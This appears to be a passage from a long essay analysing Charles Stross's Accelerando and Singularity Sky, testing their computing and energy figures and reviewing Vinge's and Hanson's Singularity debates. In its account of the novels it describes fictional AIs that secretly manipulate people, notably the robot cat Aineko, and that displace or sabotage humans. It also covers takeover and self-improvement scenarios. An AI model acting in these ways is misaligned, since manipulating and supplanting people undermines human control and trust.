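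Manfred hopes to sell a network of such companies to Italian Communists as a planned economy that can outperform the market. Gianni Vittoria, a former minister and professor of Marxist economics, admires the design but turns it down. He is happy for the companies to need no people, but "they must not direct the activities of human beings". Manfred objects that the market is an abstract machine too, and a bad one. Gianni would rather take things out of the economy. Nobody pays for air, and he thinks uploaded minds shouldn't have to pay for processor time either.

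Gianni worried that companies would order people around. By the 2050s, in "Nightfall", a bulletin blames humanity's downfall on "self-aware corporations". These corporations don't give people orders, because they no longer want anything people can do.

### Taking the planets apart

On his first evening in Amsterdam, Manfred tells Franklin that the solar system is "dumb all over" and that people should turn it into computers, starting with the smaller bodies. He has in mind a Matrioshka brain, a design that the American computer scientist Robert Bradbury had proposed in the late 1990s and named after Russian nesting dolls. It consists of nested shells around the sun, each a swarm of small computers. The innermost shell runs on sunlight, and each of the others runs on waste heat from the shell inside it and gives off cooler heat, until the outermost radiates faint warmth into space. Manfred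 expects this to take at least twenty or thirty years, which he considers very long-term.

His daughter, Amber Macx, begins the work in "Halo", set in the 2030s. She runs away from Pamela to a ship orbiting Jupiter, starts a chain of automatic factories on the moons and becomes queen of the territory they build. In the next story, "Router", her lasers push a tiny starship carrying an uploaded copy of Amber and dozens of other people towards an alien device almost three light years away. While they travel, the minds at home dismantle Mercury and start on Venus. By "Curator", in the 2070s, they are dismantling Mars and the Moon too. Some of the remaining people live in cities hanging from balloons in Saturn's atmosphere, and in "Elector" the rest are trying to leave Earth before it also becomes part of the brain.

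### The figures in the bulletins

Stross gives enough numbers for readers to check the growth. He measures computing power in millions of instructions per second (MIPS) and compares it with the mass of the planets, which he puts at 2 × 10³⁰ grams.

In "Lobsters", 50,000 babies are born each day, while factories make 250,000 circuit boards, each with about a tenth of a brain's computing power. The factories are therefore adding the equivalent of 25,000 brains a day, half as many as births add. The bulletin predicts that silicon will take the lead in fourteen months, which is correct if the factories' output doubles in that time. Stross's birth figure is only about a seventh of the real one, which was roughly 360,000 a day when he was writing. But because output grows exponentially, using the right figure would add nearly three doublings and delay the crossing by only a little over three years.

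The forecast date slips in any case. "Troubadour" takes place three years after "Lobsters", and the crossing is still ten months away in its bulletin. According to the bulletin, the solar system will reach one MIPS per gram about ten years after that, followed by the Singularity, "a vanishing point beyond which extrapolating progress becomes meaningless". Manfred remarks in "Lobsters" that the KGB has been gone for more than twenty years, so that story is set in about 2012 at the earliest. "Troubadour" would then be set no earlier than about 2015, and the solar system would reach one MIPS per gram no earlier than about 2026.

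Growth has to speed up to meet that date. In "Troubadour", factories add 10²³ MIPS a day. If their output has been doubling every fourteen months, their total output so far is about 6 × 10²⁵ MIPS, and one MIPS per gram is another fifteen doublings away. At fourteen months each, those doublings would take seventeen and a half years, but the date in the bulletin is eleven years away, so the average doubling time has to fall below nine months. The doubling time in "Halo" is consistent with this, at twenty million seconds, or seven and a half months.

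| Date in the book | Machines' computing power, in MIPS | MIPS per gram of planet | Machines' share of all thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2015 | 6 × 10²⁵ | 0.00003 | Under 1% |
| About 2020 | Over 10²⁸ | Over 0.005 | Over half |
| 2030s | 10³³ | 500 | 99.999% |
| Early 2040s | 2 × 10³³ | 1,000 | 99.9995% |
| By about 2050 | 10⁴² | 500 billion | Nearly all |

In this table, people's brains total about 10²⁸ MIPS, Stross's figure for the 2030s, which implies 10¹⁸ MIPS per brain. In "Lobsters", the minimum for a brain is about 10¹¹ MIPS, ten million times less. The two figures don't strictly contradict each other, but the minimum is too low to be very useful.

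The book is also vague about when the Singularity happens. "Troubadour" implies the late 2020s. A bulletin in "Elector", set in the 2080s, gives the date as "singularity plus one gigasecond", or nearly 32 years, which puts the event in the 2050s. The bulletin adds that nobody is sure when or whether it happened.

### Where the growth has to stop

Growth stalls once before the end. At the start of "Router", several years after "Halo", the solar system is at 1,000 MIPS per gram, only double the earlier figure. The machines have used up the matter they can easily reach, and nearly all the rest is beneath the planets' crusts.

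They get past this limit by dismantling whole planets, and before the end of "Router" they have 10⁴² MIPS, 500 million times more than before. That is 29 doublings, or one about every four months if they all happen within ten years. Yet the shells contain barely a thousandth of the planets' mass, so most of the gain must have come from better computers rather than more material, though the bulletins emphasize the material.

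If the computers stop improving, converting the other 99.9 per cent of the mass would multiply their power by only 1,000, or ten more doublings. That is about six years' growth at the pace of "Halo", but Jupiter has roughly 70 per cent of the mass and is extremely hard to take apart. The sun's entire output could lift Mercury's material out of its own gravity in about 80 minutes and Earth's in a week, but Jupiter's would take nearly two centuries. Stross acknowledges in a bulletin in "Curator" that even all the sun's energy could not do the job faster.

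Energy is an even tighter limit than the supply of planets to build with, and one he seems to have overlooked. The sun gives out about 4 × 10²⁶ watts. Shared among 10⁴² MIPS, that is 4 × 10⁻²² joules per instruction. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, seven times what the machines would have for each instruction. They could manage if they computed "reversibly", erasing almost nothing, or if their outermost shell were at 40 degrees above absolute zero. But a shell that cold would have to be almost a hundred times as far from the sun as Earth is to get rid of the heat.

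Growth that stops at 10⁴⁰ MIPS would still leave the people in the story far behind. But the Singularity in *Accelerando* is a very steep rise that eventually levels off, and a bulletin in "Nightfall" describes the curve as a sigmoid, or S-shape.

### Why the aliens stay at home

If civilisations tend to turn their planets into computers, some alien civilisation should have done so long ago and spread across the galaxy. Yet nobody has noticed any aliens, a puzzle known as the Fermi paradox. In *Accelerando*, aliens exist, but most never leave their own star.

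Stross's explanation is bandwidth, the amount of data a connection can carry per second. A mind in a Matrioshka brain is enormous and constantly exchanges data with its neighbours. A starship can carry very little of such a mind or the data it exchanges. Amber's ship is the size of a drink can, takes about seven years to travel three light years, and runs its passengers' minds at no more than normal human speed. Even the aliens' wormholes, shortcuts through space that carry data between stars, have too little bandwidth for a mind of that size. An emigrant would have to leave most of itself behind and would lose its connection to everything that had made it powerful.

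The length of the voyage makes things worse. According to a bulletin in "Router", the fastest minds at home will experience many billions of years before the ship returns, so they must think roughly a billion times faster than people do. A commenter on *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story* (2025), a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, explains that the economy that paid for a probe would therefore have changed a billion times over by the time the probe reached another star, so no investor would ever see a return.

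The same commenter doesn't believe it, because investors needn't wait. A woman of eighty can sensibly plant oaks if someone will buy the young trees from her next year and can then sell them to someone else. Similarly, a mind that cares only about the next second could buy a claim on a distant star and sell it a second later. Stross could answer that this works only if each buyer trusts that there will be another. In his solar system, the rules of the economy change so fast that a claim might be worthless before anyone could sell it.

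The argument also counts against the Matrioshka brain itself. For a mind running at a billion times human speed, light moves only about 30 centimetres in what feels like a second, and a message from one side of Mercury's old orbit to the other would seem to take 12,000 years. Minds that found distance unbearable would have no use for most of the brain. If they are willing to spread across the inner solar system anyway, it is harder to see why they would all stop there.

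Every civilization would also have to stop expanding. The LessWrong poster, replying to the comment, finds it unreasonable that nobody sends out a self-copying probe, and asks why there are no pioneers who would rather rule an empty system than live in the slums of a crowded one. A probe doesn't have to be clever, so limited bandwidth wouldn't stop it. In "Survivor", the book's own pioneers, people who have stayed close to human, settle around a dim star, build colonies and take over the aliens' wormholes within about three centuries. The narrator comments that there are advantages to "not being too intelligent". But if slow minds make good colonists, the galaxy should be full of them.

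Limited bandwidth therefore helps explain why most superhuman minds stay where they are, but it doesn't adequately explain why the galaxy is silent. Stross doesn't treat this limit as a universal law. His astronomers think that about 70 per cent of the ordinary matter in the Andromeda galaxy has already been turned into computers.

### Displacement without hatred

By the 2070s, capitalism has given way to Economics 2.0, a set of methods that allocate resources much better than markets do. People cannot take part in it without "dehumanizing cognitive surgery". The most advanced minds, descended from uploaded people, AIs and companies, are known to everyone else as the Vile Offspring.

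A welcome leaflet for new arrivals on Saturn explains what is left for people. Food, housing and monster trucks are free, and the society is richer than any in human history, but compared with its neighbours it is a "poverty-stricken backwater". Forming a limited company is a crime. The leaflet also lists acts that are legal but merely stupid, such as giving your bank details to the son of the Nigerian Minister of Finance or signing a contract with anything that runs Economics 2.0.

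This process can harm people even if nobody in it dislikes them. A company that doesn't have to wait for human decisions beats one that does, and the resources people need to stay alive eventually become worth more as parts of a computer. Economists' standard reply is that trade benefits both sides even when one is worse at everything, because a slow worker can still do the jobs that matter least to a fast one. But this theory, called comparative advantage, guarantees only that people gain something from trade, and the gain may not be enough to live on.

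The book's figures show how this could happen. A person needs about 100 watts of food energy, which takes 10,000 watts of sunlight to grow if crops store one per cent of the light that falls on them. If a brain is equivalent to 10¹⁸ MIPS, the half-built Matrioshka brain runs one human-sized mind on about 400 watts. The sunlight that feeds one person could therefore run 25 uploads, none of whom sleep, and a human worker who had to bid for that sunlight would need to earn as much as all of them together. With the much lower estimate of the brain's computing power in "Lobsters", the number of uploads is 250 million.

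That is bad for people who have to buy sunlight, but the owners of farmland could rent it to the machines and live in luxury without working. Competition alone could ruin them only if they lost their property, perhaps through contracts they didn't understand, as the leaflet warns. The Vile Offspring, however, mean to recycle the Earth to fill a gap in their shells, and they don't appear to be planning to buy it. So competition explains why people stop mattering to the economy, but the loss of their planet is closer to theft. The process also involves some ill will, since a bulletin in "Elector" describes the latest generation as "less overtly hostile" than those of the fifties and seventies.

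Gianni's idea of taking necessities out of the economy works on Saturn for a while because the city's executive enforces it. By then the executive is a superhuman mind that happens to like the company of people.

### A slow and fairly kind takeoff?

Several decades pass in *Accelerando* between roughly human-level machines and the Vile Offspring, so the takeoff is slow by the usual definition. *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story* complains that people who expect a slow takeoff tend to picture only its early years, when everything still makes sense. They imagine many rival powers, defensive technology that stops any of them from winning, and something like a normal economy. The poster thinks such a world is unlikely but wants to see where it would lead, and finds that Stross more or less worked this out twenty years ago. The post puts the novel's bulletins together so that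 they can be read as a forecast.

Much of that forecast is surprisingly cheerful. In the 2040s, satellites stop most of the missiles in a nuclear war between India and Pakistan. The World Health Organization, now a sort of immune system for the planet, contains a million outbreaks of runaway nanomachines. At the "moment of maximum change", ten billion people are alive and eight in ten have joined in. No single machine seizes power. A commenter contrasts this with Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep*, in which explorers accidentally wake an ancient AI that makes itself superintelligent and kills them. In Stross's book, an abundance of computers carries all of society past the point where people can understand it.

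The poster calls this about as optimistic as such a world can plausibly be without a friendly AI powerful enough to set up permanent safeguards, and still doubts that people would survive as well as they do in the book. A single expansionist mind would be enough to threaten all matter, including the dim stars where the refugees live. It is also unclear whether the Vile Offspring are conscious. If they aren't, the solar system would be full of activity that nobody experiences.

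Another of the poster's objections comes from the economist Robin Hanson. Once somebody has claimed all the matter, resources stop growing while minds that can copy themselves keep multiplying. If their number doubles every year and the sun's output stays the same, each mind's share of the energy falls a thousandfold in ten years. Without an enforced limit on copying, the uploads end up as poor as medieval peasants. The book hardly deals with this, although its machines can reproduce more easily than any peasant could.

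Stross then replied in the comments. He wrote that the book was "a lot less optimistic" than the poster thought, and that the post had missed that the narrator is Aineko. Manfred's robot cat is really a superhuman AI that isn't benevolent and has discovered that people are easier to manipulate if it looks like a pet. By "Elector" most of humanity is dead, and the survivors in the last story are simulations that Aineko runs for its own reasons. In May 2026, posting as cstross on the programmers' forum Hacker News, he told readers never to let anyone call the book "techno-optimistic or pro-AI", because the human species is extinct by the end.

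The poster admitted missing or forgetting this, which is understandable. According to the bulletin in "Elector", there are six billion humans, or sixty billion counting simulations and copies, and most of those with bodies still live on Earth. That is hard to reconcile with a humanity that is mostly dead, unless the cat is lying. If Stross's account is right, though, the book is a poor model for a balance of power, because one machine has been quietly managing the main characters for much of the story.

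The ending is an extinction only if the simulated survivors are not people. In Amsterdam, Manfred insisted that a mind running on a computer is a person with rights. By his standard, the survivors are people whose problem is that a cat owns them.

### Manfred's agents from the vantage point of 2026

The LessWrong poster thought in 2025 that most of the technology in "Lobsters" could just about be built, though it was much less widespread than in the story. Readers in 2026 have compared Manfred's glasses to the AI agents that people now send on errands. Stross doesn't think the story took much foresight. He says that when he wrote it in 1998, it was already obvious where things were heading.

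The details about living with software agents have aged well. Manfred's agents get in each other's way and leave him with a very short attention span. When he goes missing, his voicemail gives a false explanation, but his partner Annette can tell it isn't true. A virus that poses as a tax auditor collects eighty billion dollars from Americans. The thief's mother worked in a call centre until callers no longer needed a person to answer.

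Stross was less accurate about the order of events. His engineers can copy a nervous system before they can write a program fit to run a factory, which is why the uploaded lobsters find work. In reality, language models became useful without anyone uploading an animal first. He also put Manfred's computers in his jacket, with 64 small clusters sewn into the pockets. Most agents in 2026 depend on data centres owned by large companies, so a modern Manfred would have less to fear from a thief than from a company cancelling his account.

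Stross's lobsters learned English by downloading *Sesame Street* and *Teletubbies* into a neural network with a billion nodes. They speak it badly, partly because they fear that the programmes contain hidden marks that would let the copyright owners trace them. Authors and publishers have since sued several AI companies over the material those companies used to train their models.

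## Can a story describe what comes after the Singularity?

The narrator of *Accelerando* is a superhuman machine, yet it tells a family story in ordinary English. According to Vinge, a writer could hardly do otherwise. Early in his career he sold "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), about a chimpanzee linked to a computer, and then tried to write about a human with the same advantage. He sent it to John W. Campbell, Asimov's old editor. LessWrong's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes his memory of the rejection letter, which began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

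### The argument for a wall

Vinge later turned Campbell's verdict into a general argument:

1. Once superhuman minds exist, they decide the events that matter.
2. A lesser mind cannot work out what a greater one will do.
3. So a writer who extrapolates honestly from the present can get no further than the arrival of such minds.

In his 1993 essay, Vinge called this limit "an opaque wall across the future" and suggested that writers of hard science fiction, who try to respect known science, had felt it first. They could once place posthuman beings millions of years in the future, but now even an empire of a few planets seemed to lie beyond the wall.

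The first premise fails if superhuman minds, like the AI at the end of *Neuromancer*, are interested in other things. In 1998 the physicist Michael Nielsen compared people with bacteria, and Vinge agreed that people have never really dominated bacteria. He thought superhuman minds might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where data could move faster, though he worried that "second and third rate superhumans" would stay behind. If superhuman minds left most human affairs alone, novelists could go on writing about those affairs.

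The second premise is more convincing about a superhuman mind's moves than about their results, since even a poor chess player can tell who will win. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky describes a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky can't predict the turn at any junction, but he is confident of reaching the airport.

*Vingean uncertainty* makes the point more exactly with a thought experiment. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down how likely you think each legal move is. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random, using your odds. Your forecast of the next move is then the same for both programs, for example a 5 per cent chance for each of twenty moves. But you expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to play badly. A strange move should worry you if Deep Blue plays it, but is probably a blunder if RandomBlue does.

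Both examples depend on a known goal. Yudkowsky has to know that his friend wants him to catch the plane, can plan a route and knows the city. Chess also limits what a player can do. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) points out that a novice who can't imagine everything a strong program might do in the game still knows that it won't knock over the board. A superhuman mind acting in the world would have no such limit, and people might not know its goals.

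Physical limits would apply to a superhuman machine whatever its aims. If one were built on Earth today, nothing it did could affect a planet ten light years away for at least ten years. Other limits would constrain the machine without making the future easier to predict. The research group AI Impacts calculates in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* that the uncertainty in a ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits one of the table's disks. After twelve bounces, an error that began at the size of an atom has grown as large as the disks. Measuring the position a thousand times more precisely, if that were possible, would extend the prediction by only about four bounces. After that, a superhuman mind could not predict the ball's path any better than a human could.

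The second premise would also rule out stories about any future, with or without a Singularity. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the growth of human knowledge, because predicting a discovery in full would mean making it. Nobody in 1900 could have described a transistor, but novelists wrote about the future anyway. *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* places the Singularity on the border between what Popper called "technological prediction", which people can use to bring something about, and "prophecy", a forecast of what will happen whatever people do.

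Vinge eventually softened his claim that nobody can know what comes after the Singularity. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, and a two-week debate followed on the Extropians' mailing list. Vinge was used to people doubting that anyone could build a mind equal to a human one, but the commentators most often challenged the claim that the future would be unknowable. Hanson complained that the word "unknowable" had become a "mental block" for people who would otherwise think seriously about the future. He also argued that a mind with human powers of understanding could understand a greater one in general terms, if slowly.

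Vinge replied that he had no "killer argument" against this. He still intuitively favoured the wall, but he claimed only that superhuman progress would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past progress. He had begun to find one kind of superhuman mind fairly easy to imagine, one whose conscious part might be no deeper than a person's but would have far better intuition to draw on. He added that if the takeoff was slow, speculating about such minds would be a matter of life and death.

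The milder claim is much easier to defend, and it doesn't rule out writing a story. But it is a bigger problem for novelists than for forecasters, who may be content to predict the outcome, because a novelist has to describe the steps that lead to it. A writer can make a character seem cleverer than the writer is. A writer who knows the murderer can give a detective brilliant deductions, and can spend a month on a reply that a character makes in a second. These techniques work for a human-level mind running very fast, but not for a mind of a different quality, because the writer could not think its thoughts in any amount of time.

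### Four ways round it

According to Stephens (2015) in *The Technological Singularity*, Stross has called the Singularity "the turd in the punchbowl of near-future SF". He meant that writers may politely ignore it but still have to deal with it. Most of the methods the SF Encyclopedia describes amount to skipping the event, stopping before it, watching it from outside, or following characters who stay roughly human.

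Vinge skipped the Singularity in *Marooned in Realtime* (1986). People who have spent fifty million years in stasis fields, inside which no time passes, come out to find no other humans on Earth and no trace of what happened to them. Someone then murders one of the survivors' leaders. The suspects blame humanity's disappearance on ecological collapse, nuclear war or aliens. A rival theory is that progress kept speeding up until, by 2200, people could increase intelligence itself, and that it is absurd to call what came next an extinction. The survivors can trace this progress only up to the time when the last of them left. One of them says that to know what the Singularity is, "You have to be there when it happens."

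A story that skips the Singularity can still make a prediction about posthumans, even though they are supposed to be unpredictable. If it shows an empty Earth afterward, it implies that all of them left.

In *A Fire Upon the Deep*, Vinge moved the wall from time into space. No intelligence can exist near the centre of the galaxy. Earth lies further out, in the Slow Zone, where true AI and faster-than-light travel are impossible. Both are possible beyond the Slow Zone, and godlike Powers live at the galaxy's edge. Stephens calls this "an admission of defeat" for a writer of hard science fiction, since Vinge never explains the physics. Vinge called it a playing field for trying out the possibilities. The invented physics makes the book useless as a forecast, but it lets minds of very different abilities meet in one plot.

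Gibson's *All Tomorrow's Parties* ends soon after Rei Toei gets her body. Gibson declined to continue her story because he couldn't imagine what would happen next.

To show the change from outside, a writer needs a character it has left behind. In Poul Anderson's *Brain Wave* (1954), everyone on Earth becomes far more intelligent, and Anderson tells part of the story through a mentally disabled farmhand whose intelligence rises to roughly the reader's level. In "The Last Question", Asimov keeps his readers outside the machines. Readers learn that the last computer has discovered how to reverse entropy, but they never learn the method.

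*Accelerando* follows characters who stay roughly human. The SF Encyclopedia says they witness the remaking of the solar system from outside, while Stephens thinks Stross writes directly about the unknowable and focuses on how disorienting it feels. Both are partly right, because the Macx family live through the whole transformation but Stross never takes the reader inside the Vile Offspring. So his main characters matter less and less, as Vinge's first premise implies.

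### The Eschaton and the Festival

Stross's *Singularity Sky* leaves the first Singularity in the back story and depicts a second one, which happens to other people. In the first, an AI called the Eschaton emerges on Earth in the twenty-first century, too quickly for anyone to notice. People find out when it removes nine-tenths of them from Earth and scatters them over thousands of light years and thousands of years of the past. It tells them it is not their god, but it gives them a commandment: "Thou shalt not violate causality within my historic light cone. Or else." It destroys any civilisation that experiments with time travel.

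The rule matters because the novel's ships travel faster than light. In Einstein's theory of relativity, people moving past each other disagree about which distant events happen at the same time. Suppose Earth sends an instantaneous message to a ship ten light years away, which is receding at 60 per cent of the speed of light. The ship replies at once, with a signal that is instantaneous from the ship's point of view. The reply reaches Earth six years before Earth sent its message. Someone could use faster-than-light ships to travel into the past in the same way and prevent the Eschaton from existing.

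In *Charlie Stross, Singularity Sky* (Lebkowsky, 2003), an online discussion of the book, Stross described the Eschaton as "a tap-dance around the yawning abyss of the Vingean singularity". He wanted to write space opera, but superhuman minds could make its human heroes irrelevant. The Eschaton solves this problem because it has one known goal and leaves most other matters to humans. Nobody in the book can explain how it moved billions of people, but everyone knows its goal well enough to predict what it will do to a planet that builds a time machine.

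Some three centuries later, one group of humans has founded the New Republic, a police state that limits most of its people to nineteenth-century technology. The Festival, which Black Gate's *You Will Know—Singularity!* describes as a travelling fleet of artificial intelligences, reaches one of the Republic's colonies and drops telephones on the city of Novy Petrograd. Anyone who picks one up hears a voice ask, "Will you entertain us?" In return for a story or some information, the Festival grants wishes. The first wishes are modest, but then Burya Rubenstein, a revolutionary, offers a tract about sudden singularities and gets a cornucopia machine, which can make almost any object.

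The state has kept its power by controlling the things people need. Once people can make these for free, the police can no longer withhold them, and the old order collapses within days. In his review of the novel for Strange Horizons, Paul Lucas calls this the colony's own "social and economic Singularity". Within weeks the governor has wished himself back into boyhood, and Rubenstein is touring the countryside in a hut that walks on chicken legs. The colonists can ask only for what they can imagine, and many of them know about marvels only from fairy tales.

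The colonists face a prediction barrier that the reader does not. Fourmilab's review notes how incomprehensible the Festival must seem to a society whose rulers have held its technology at the level of the railway age. A reader in 2003 who owned a mobile phone and had heard of nanotechnology could follow events much more easily. Stross can therefore describe characters facing something they cannot understand without having to go beyond his own understanding.

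The New Republic sends a battle fleet by a route that takes it slightly back in time, which its commanders hope will surprise the Festival without provoking the Eschaton. Martin Springfield, an engineer working on the fleet's engines, is secretly the Eschaton's agent and spoils the plan, and the Festival's defences quickly destroy the ships. This gives Stross a spy story on a human scale, but it is odd that a machine able to relocate most of humanity needs an engineer to carry out its sabotage.

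The sequel, *Iron Sunrise* (2004), has the same difficulty. An artificial supernova destroys the planet New Moscow, whose few survivors launch missiles at a trade rival, New Dresden. New Dresden is innocent, so Rachel Mansour, a United Nations envoy from the first book, has to find the real culprit before the missiles arrive. The only person with the evidence is a teenager who calls herself Wednesday Shadowmist, and she doesn't know where she might be hiding it. There would be no detective story if the Eschaton could announce who did it, but if it can't find out, it is less superhuman than it seemed. Stross wrote no third book, which HiLobrow's *Diamond Age 75 (72)* (2020) regrets, although it finds the first book's moral about free information tedious.

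### If anything can follow

Pawel Frelik made a general objection to such fiction in the Los Angeles Review of Books in 2012. Hard science fiction claims to be disciplined because it reasons from known science. If we can't know anything about what follows the Singularity, it can't reason past that point, and "each vision becomes as good as any other". Stross could have made the Festival collect something other than stories, and no reader could prove him wrong.

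Frelik also suggests that the Singularity, like other science-fiction scenarios, is "ultimately a tool for thinking about other things". Stross's account of how he wrote the book supports this. He told the online discussion that it was a critique of a kind of conservatism that holds that most people exist to be led, which he associated with the philosopher Leo Strauss. He modelled the fleet on the Russian one that the Japanese destroyed at Tsushima after it had sailed halfway round the world in 1904 and 1905. An early draft had no Festival. Stross added it because his rigid society needed something to collide with. Oblomovka, in *near future science fiction*, thought he had based it on the Edinburgh Festival, which takes place in his home city. Stephens similarly reads Economics 2.0 in *Accelerando* as an exaggerated version of financial derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price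 of something else.

This is a good defence of the novels, but it gives little reason to trust them about the future. A story about the fall of a police state can be perceptive whether or not anyone ever builds a superhuman machine, so its perceptiveness is no evidence of what such a machine would do.

Frelik's charge is still too sweeping, because readers do find mistakes in these books. Lucas objects that the New Republic's fleet should not have been helpless against a cloud of tiny machines. He argues that the machines are much like microbes, so an electrified hull, magnetic fields or even a strong disinfectant ought to have had some effect. The computers in *Accelerando* seem to need more energy than the sun can give them. Neither objection would make sense if every vision were as good as any other. Writers can extrapolate the energy, the distances and the behaviour of the people left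 behind, and readers can check these, but not what the superhuman minds want. In *Singularity Sky*, Stross simply has the Eschaton tell them.

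## Stross's arguments against a coming Singularity

Readers of *Accelerando* kept emailing Stross on the assumption that he was a zealot who expected the Singularity soon and meant to upload himself when it came. He found this "mildly distressing" and summed up his case against the Singularity as "Santa Claus doesn't exist" in *Three arguments against the singularity* (Stross, 2011), a reply he posted on his blog on 22 June 2011.

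Stross had taken part in the Extropians' online discussions since the early 1990s, and the roboticist Hans Moravec's writing about uploading had first drawn him in. In a comment, he wrote that he wasn't convinced that the Singularity would not happen, but that he was "deathly tired" of a "cheerleader squad" who wanted to know to the femtosecond when they could leave their bodies behind. A reader copied the comment into the discussion of *Stross on Singularity*, Robin Hanson's reply to the essay, published on Overcoming Bias. A year later, Stross and Cory Doctorow published a satire, *The Rapture of the Nerds*, a phrase Stross also uses in the essay.

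Stross admits in the essay that he can't disprove a hard takeoff, but he still makes a definite forecast that there will be no takeoff, hard or slow, and that AI will not set off any other kind of exponential growth. Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity* (2011) highlighted this forecast the same day. Stross expected machines to respond more and more attentively to people's needs, with the intelligence of "the serving hand rather than the commanding brain".

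### Obliging machines

His argument about AI runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who wants to build a superhuman machine must first build one equal to a human.
2. Human intelligence comes from a body that evolved to survive, so it brings along sleep, laziness, moods and motives of its own.
3. People pay for machines that do useful work, so they will leave those things out.
4. Therefore nobody is likely to build a machine equal to a human, or a superhuman one after it.

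Stross did not want a self-driving car that would argue with him about where to go. He also thought society might restrict research on software that could be conscious, much as it restricts destructive research on human embryos. In his novel *Rule 34*, he used the novelist Karl Schroeder's idea that an AI's sense of self might centre on the person it serves, so that it feels that person's needs as its own. Stross saw almost no chance that such a machine would try to make itself smarter.

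Hanson posted his own doubts about self-improving AI the same day, and Stross linked to them. But Hanson called Stross's essay "strong on emotion, but weak on argument". He pointed out that most thoughtful believers in the Singularity also expect designers to make AI obliging. That expectation has little bearing on when AI will arrive, how fast it will improve or how fast the economy will then grow.

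Readers on LessWrong complained that Stross confused intelligence with consciousness. A machine can have a reason to become smarter without caring about itself, because intelligence helps with almost any goal. On Stross's own blog, a reader doubted the claim that nobody would build a machine with a will, since he could name half a dozen people, himself included, who would do it tomorrow.

A simpler problem is that Stross gives a reason to think machines won't decide to improve themselves, but no reason to think people won't tell them to. Suppose an AI has no wishes and does whatever its owner asks. The owner wants to sell a better product, so he asks the AI to design a better AI, then asks the new one to do the same. This is Good's loop, even though only the owner wants the improvement.

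Stross made a stronger argument in the comments. A reader suggested that it might be very hard, perhaps impossible, for an AI to raise its own intelligence quickly without breaking itself. Stross agreed, and added that the human brain may be so finely adapted to its job, as the operating system of "a shaved plains ape", that nobody could easily adjust it. This is a good objection to the idea of improving a copied brain, but a weaker one when applied to software that engineers can change, test and throw away if the change fails.

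The novelist Ramez Naam reached a similar conclusion on economic grounds. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, an updated version of a post he had written for Stross's blog, he said that very little work on strong AI was going on because nobody had much incentive to do it. That reason no longer holds. Google's parent company alone plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

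### Uploading and simulated ancestors

Stross does not think uploading is obviously impossible. He argues that it would cause a great deal of trouble and be less use than people hope:

1. A working upload would suggest that a mind is a pattern in the brain and not an immortal soul.
2. People who believe in an afterlife would therefore fight uploading harder than they have fought abortion.
3. Human minds evolved in bodies and in natural surroundings, and would do badly without them.
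4. So even if uploading works, it will spread only after a bitter conflict, and people may not get much out of it.

In the comments, Stross explained that religious believers might say the computer holds a soulless copy, so uploading kills people, or that it has trapped a soul and cut it off from God. If they accepted that there was no soul, they would also have to accept that their dead relatives were gone. For the third premise, he quoted Moravec, who compared an uploaded human among native AIs to someone in a deep-sea diving suit "plodding along among a troupe of acrobatic dolphins".

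A Christian reader of the blog replied that his religion had no basic objection to intelligent beings without souls, and that Christians had discussed such beings, including dwarfs, for centuries. On LessWrong, readers said that a mostly secular country could develop uploading whatever believers elsewhere thought of it, and that a computer able to simulate a brain could also simulate a body for it. These replies seem right. Religious opposition might well delay uploading in some countries, but to prevent it, a "holy war to end holy wars" would have to reach every country.

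Hanson granted that unmodified human uploads would eventually lose out to other minds. He wanted to know whether they would arrive before powerful AI, and how long they would be dominant. Even a short period could matter. If a thousand copies of one engineer each worked at ten times human speed, they would do ten thousand years of work in a year, though none would be cleverer than the original.

The essay also criticises Nick Bostrom's simulation argument. If civilisations like ours usually go on to run many detailed simulations of their ancestors, then most minds with experiences like ours are simulated, and we probably are too. Stross objects that people inside a simulation can't test whether they are in one, and that a claim nobody can test is no help in deciding how to live. He concludes that we should not arrange our lives around it. He also suspects that anyone capable of running such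 a simulation would take no interest in ancestors as primitive as us.

Hanson accepted that few of our descendants would bother to simulate their ancestors, but there might be an enormous number of descendants. Roughly 100 billion people have lived so far. Suppose, for illustration, that they have a million billion descendants. If one in a million of these simulates a single ancestor, there will be a billion simulated people, or one for every hundred real ones. If one in a thousand does, which is still few, simulated people will outnumber real ones by ten to one.

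LessWrong readers were more willing to grant Stross this point but couldn't see what it had to do with the Singularity, and logically the two are almost unrelated. One reader guessed that he was attacking several beliefs together because the same people tended to hold all of them. The essay's ending supports this guess. Stross calls the subject "computational theology" and says it is unwise to live as if any of it will arrive in his lifetime. That is sound advice for someone who neglects his health because he expects to upload his mind, but it has no bearing on whether AI will take off.

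### Companies as slow AIs

In December 2017 Stross gave a talk at a hackers' congress in Leipzig. The text of the talk, *dude you broke the future* (Stross, 2018), begins with the observation that for all but the last three centuries of our species' 300,000 years, people could expect life in fifty years' time to be much like life fifty years before. He then described companies as very old, very slow AIs. A company's founders may want to make cars or cure diseases, but a company that runs out of money fails, so every company ends up pursuing revenue, whatever its founders wanted. Stross compared this to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips because that is its only goal.

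A company resembles a superhuman machine in several ways. It can design and build an airliner, which no single employee could. It can outlive its founders and replace any of its parts, including the chief executive. If an employee refuses to do something profitable but nasty, it can usually find one who will, and if a government tries to restrain it, it can hire lobbyists. Anyone who has tried to stop a large company from doing something has had a little practice in dealing with a powerful system whose aims are slightly wrong.

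Companies lack Good's loop. Reorganising its management does not make a firm better at reorganising, or at least not enough to make the next round bigger than the last. Companies have existed for more than four hundred years without one becoming far more capable than the rest of humanity. A company can also make decisions only as fast as its staff can read, argue and hold meetings, and a successful one can't copy itself overnight. Companies need people's cooperation for nearly everything they do, so employees can obstruct them by striking or leaking their plans to a newspaper.

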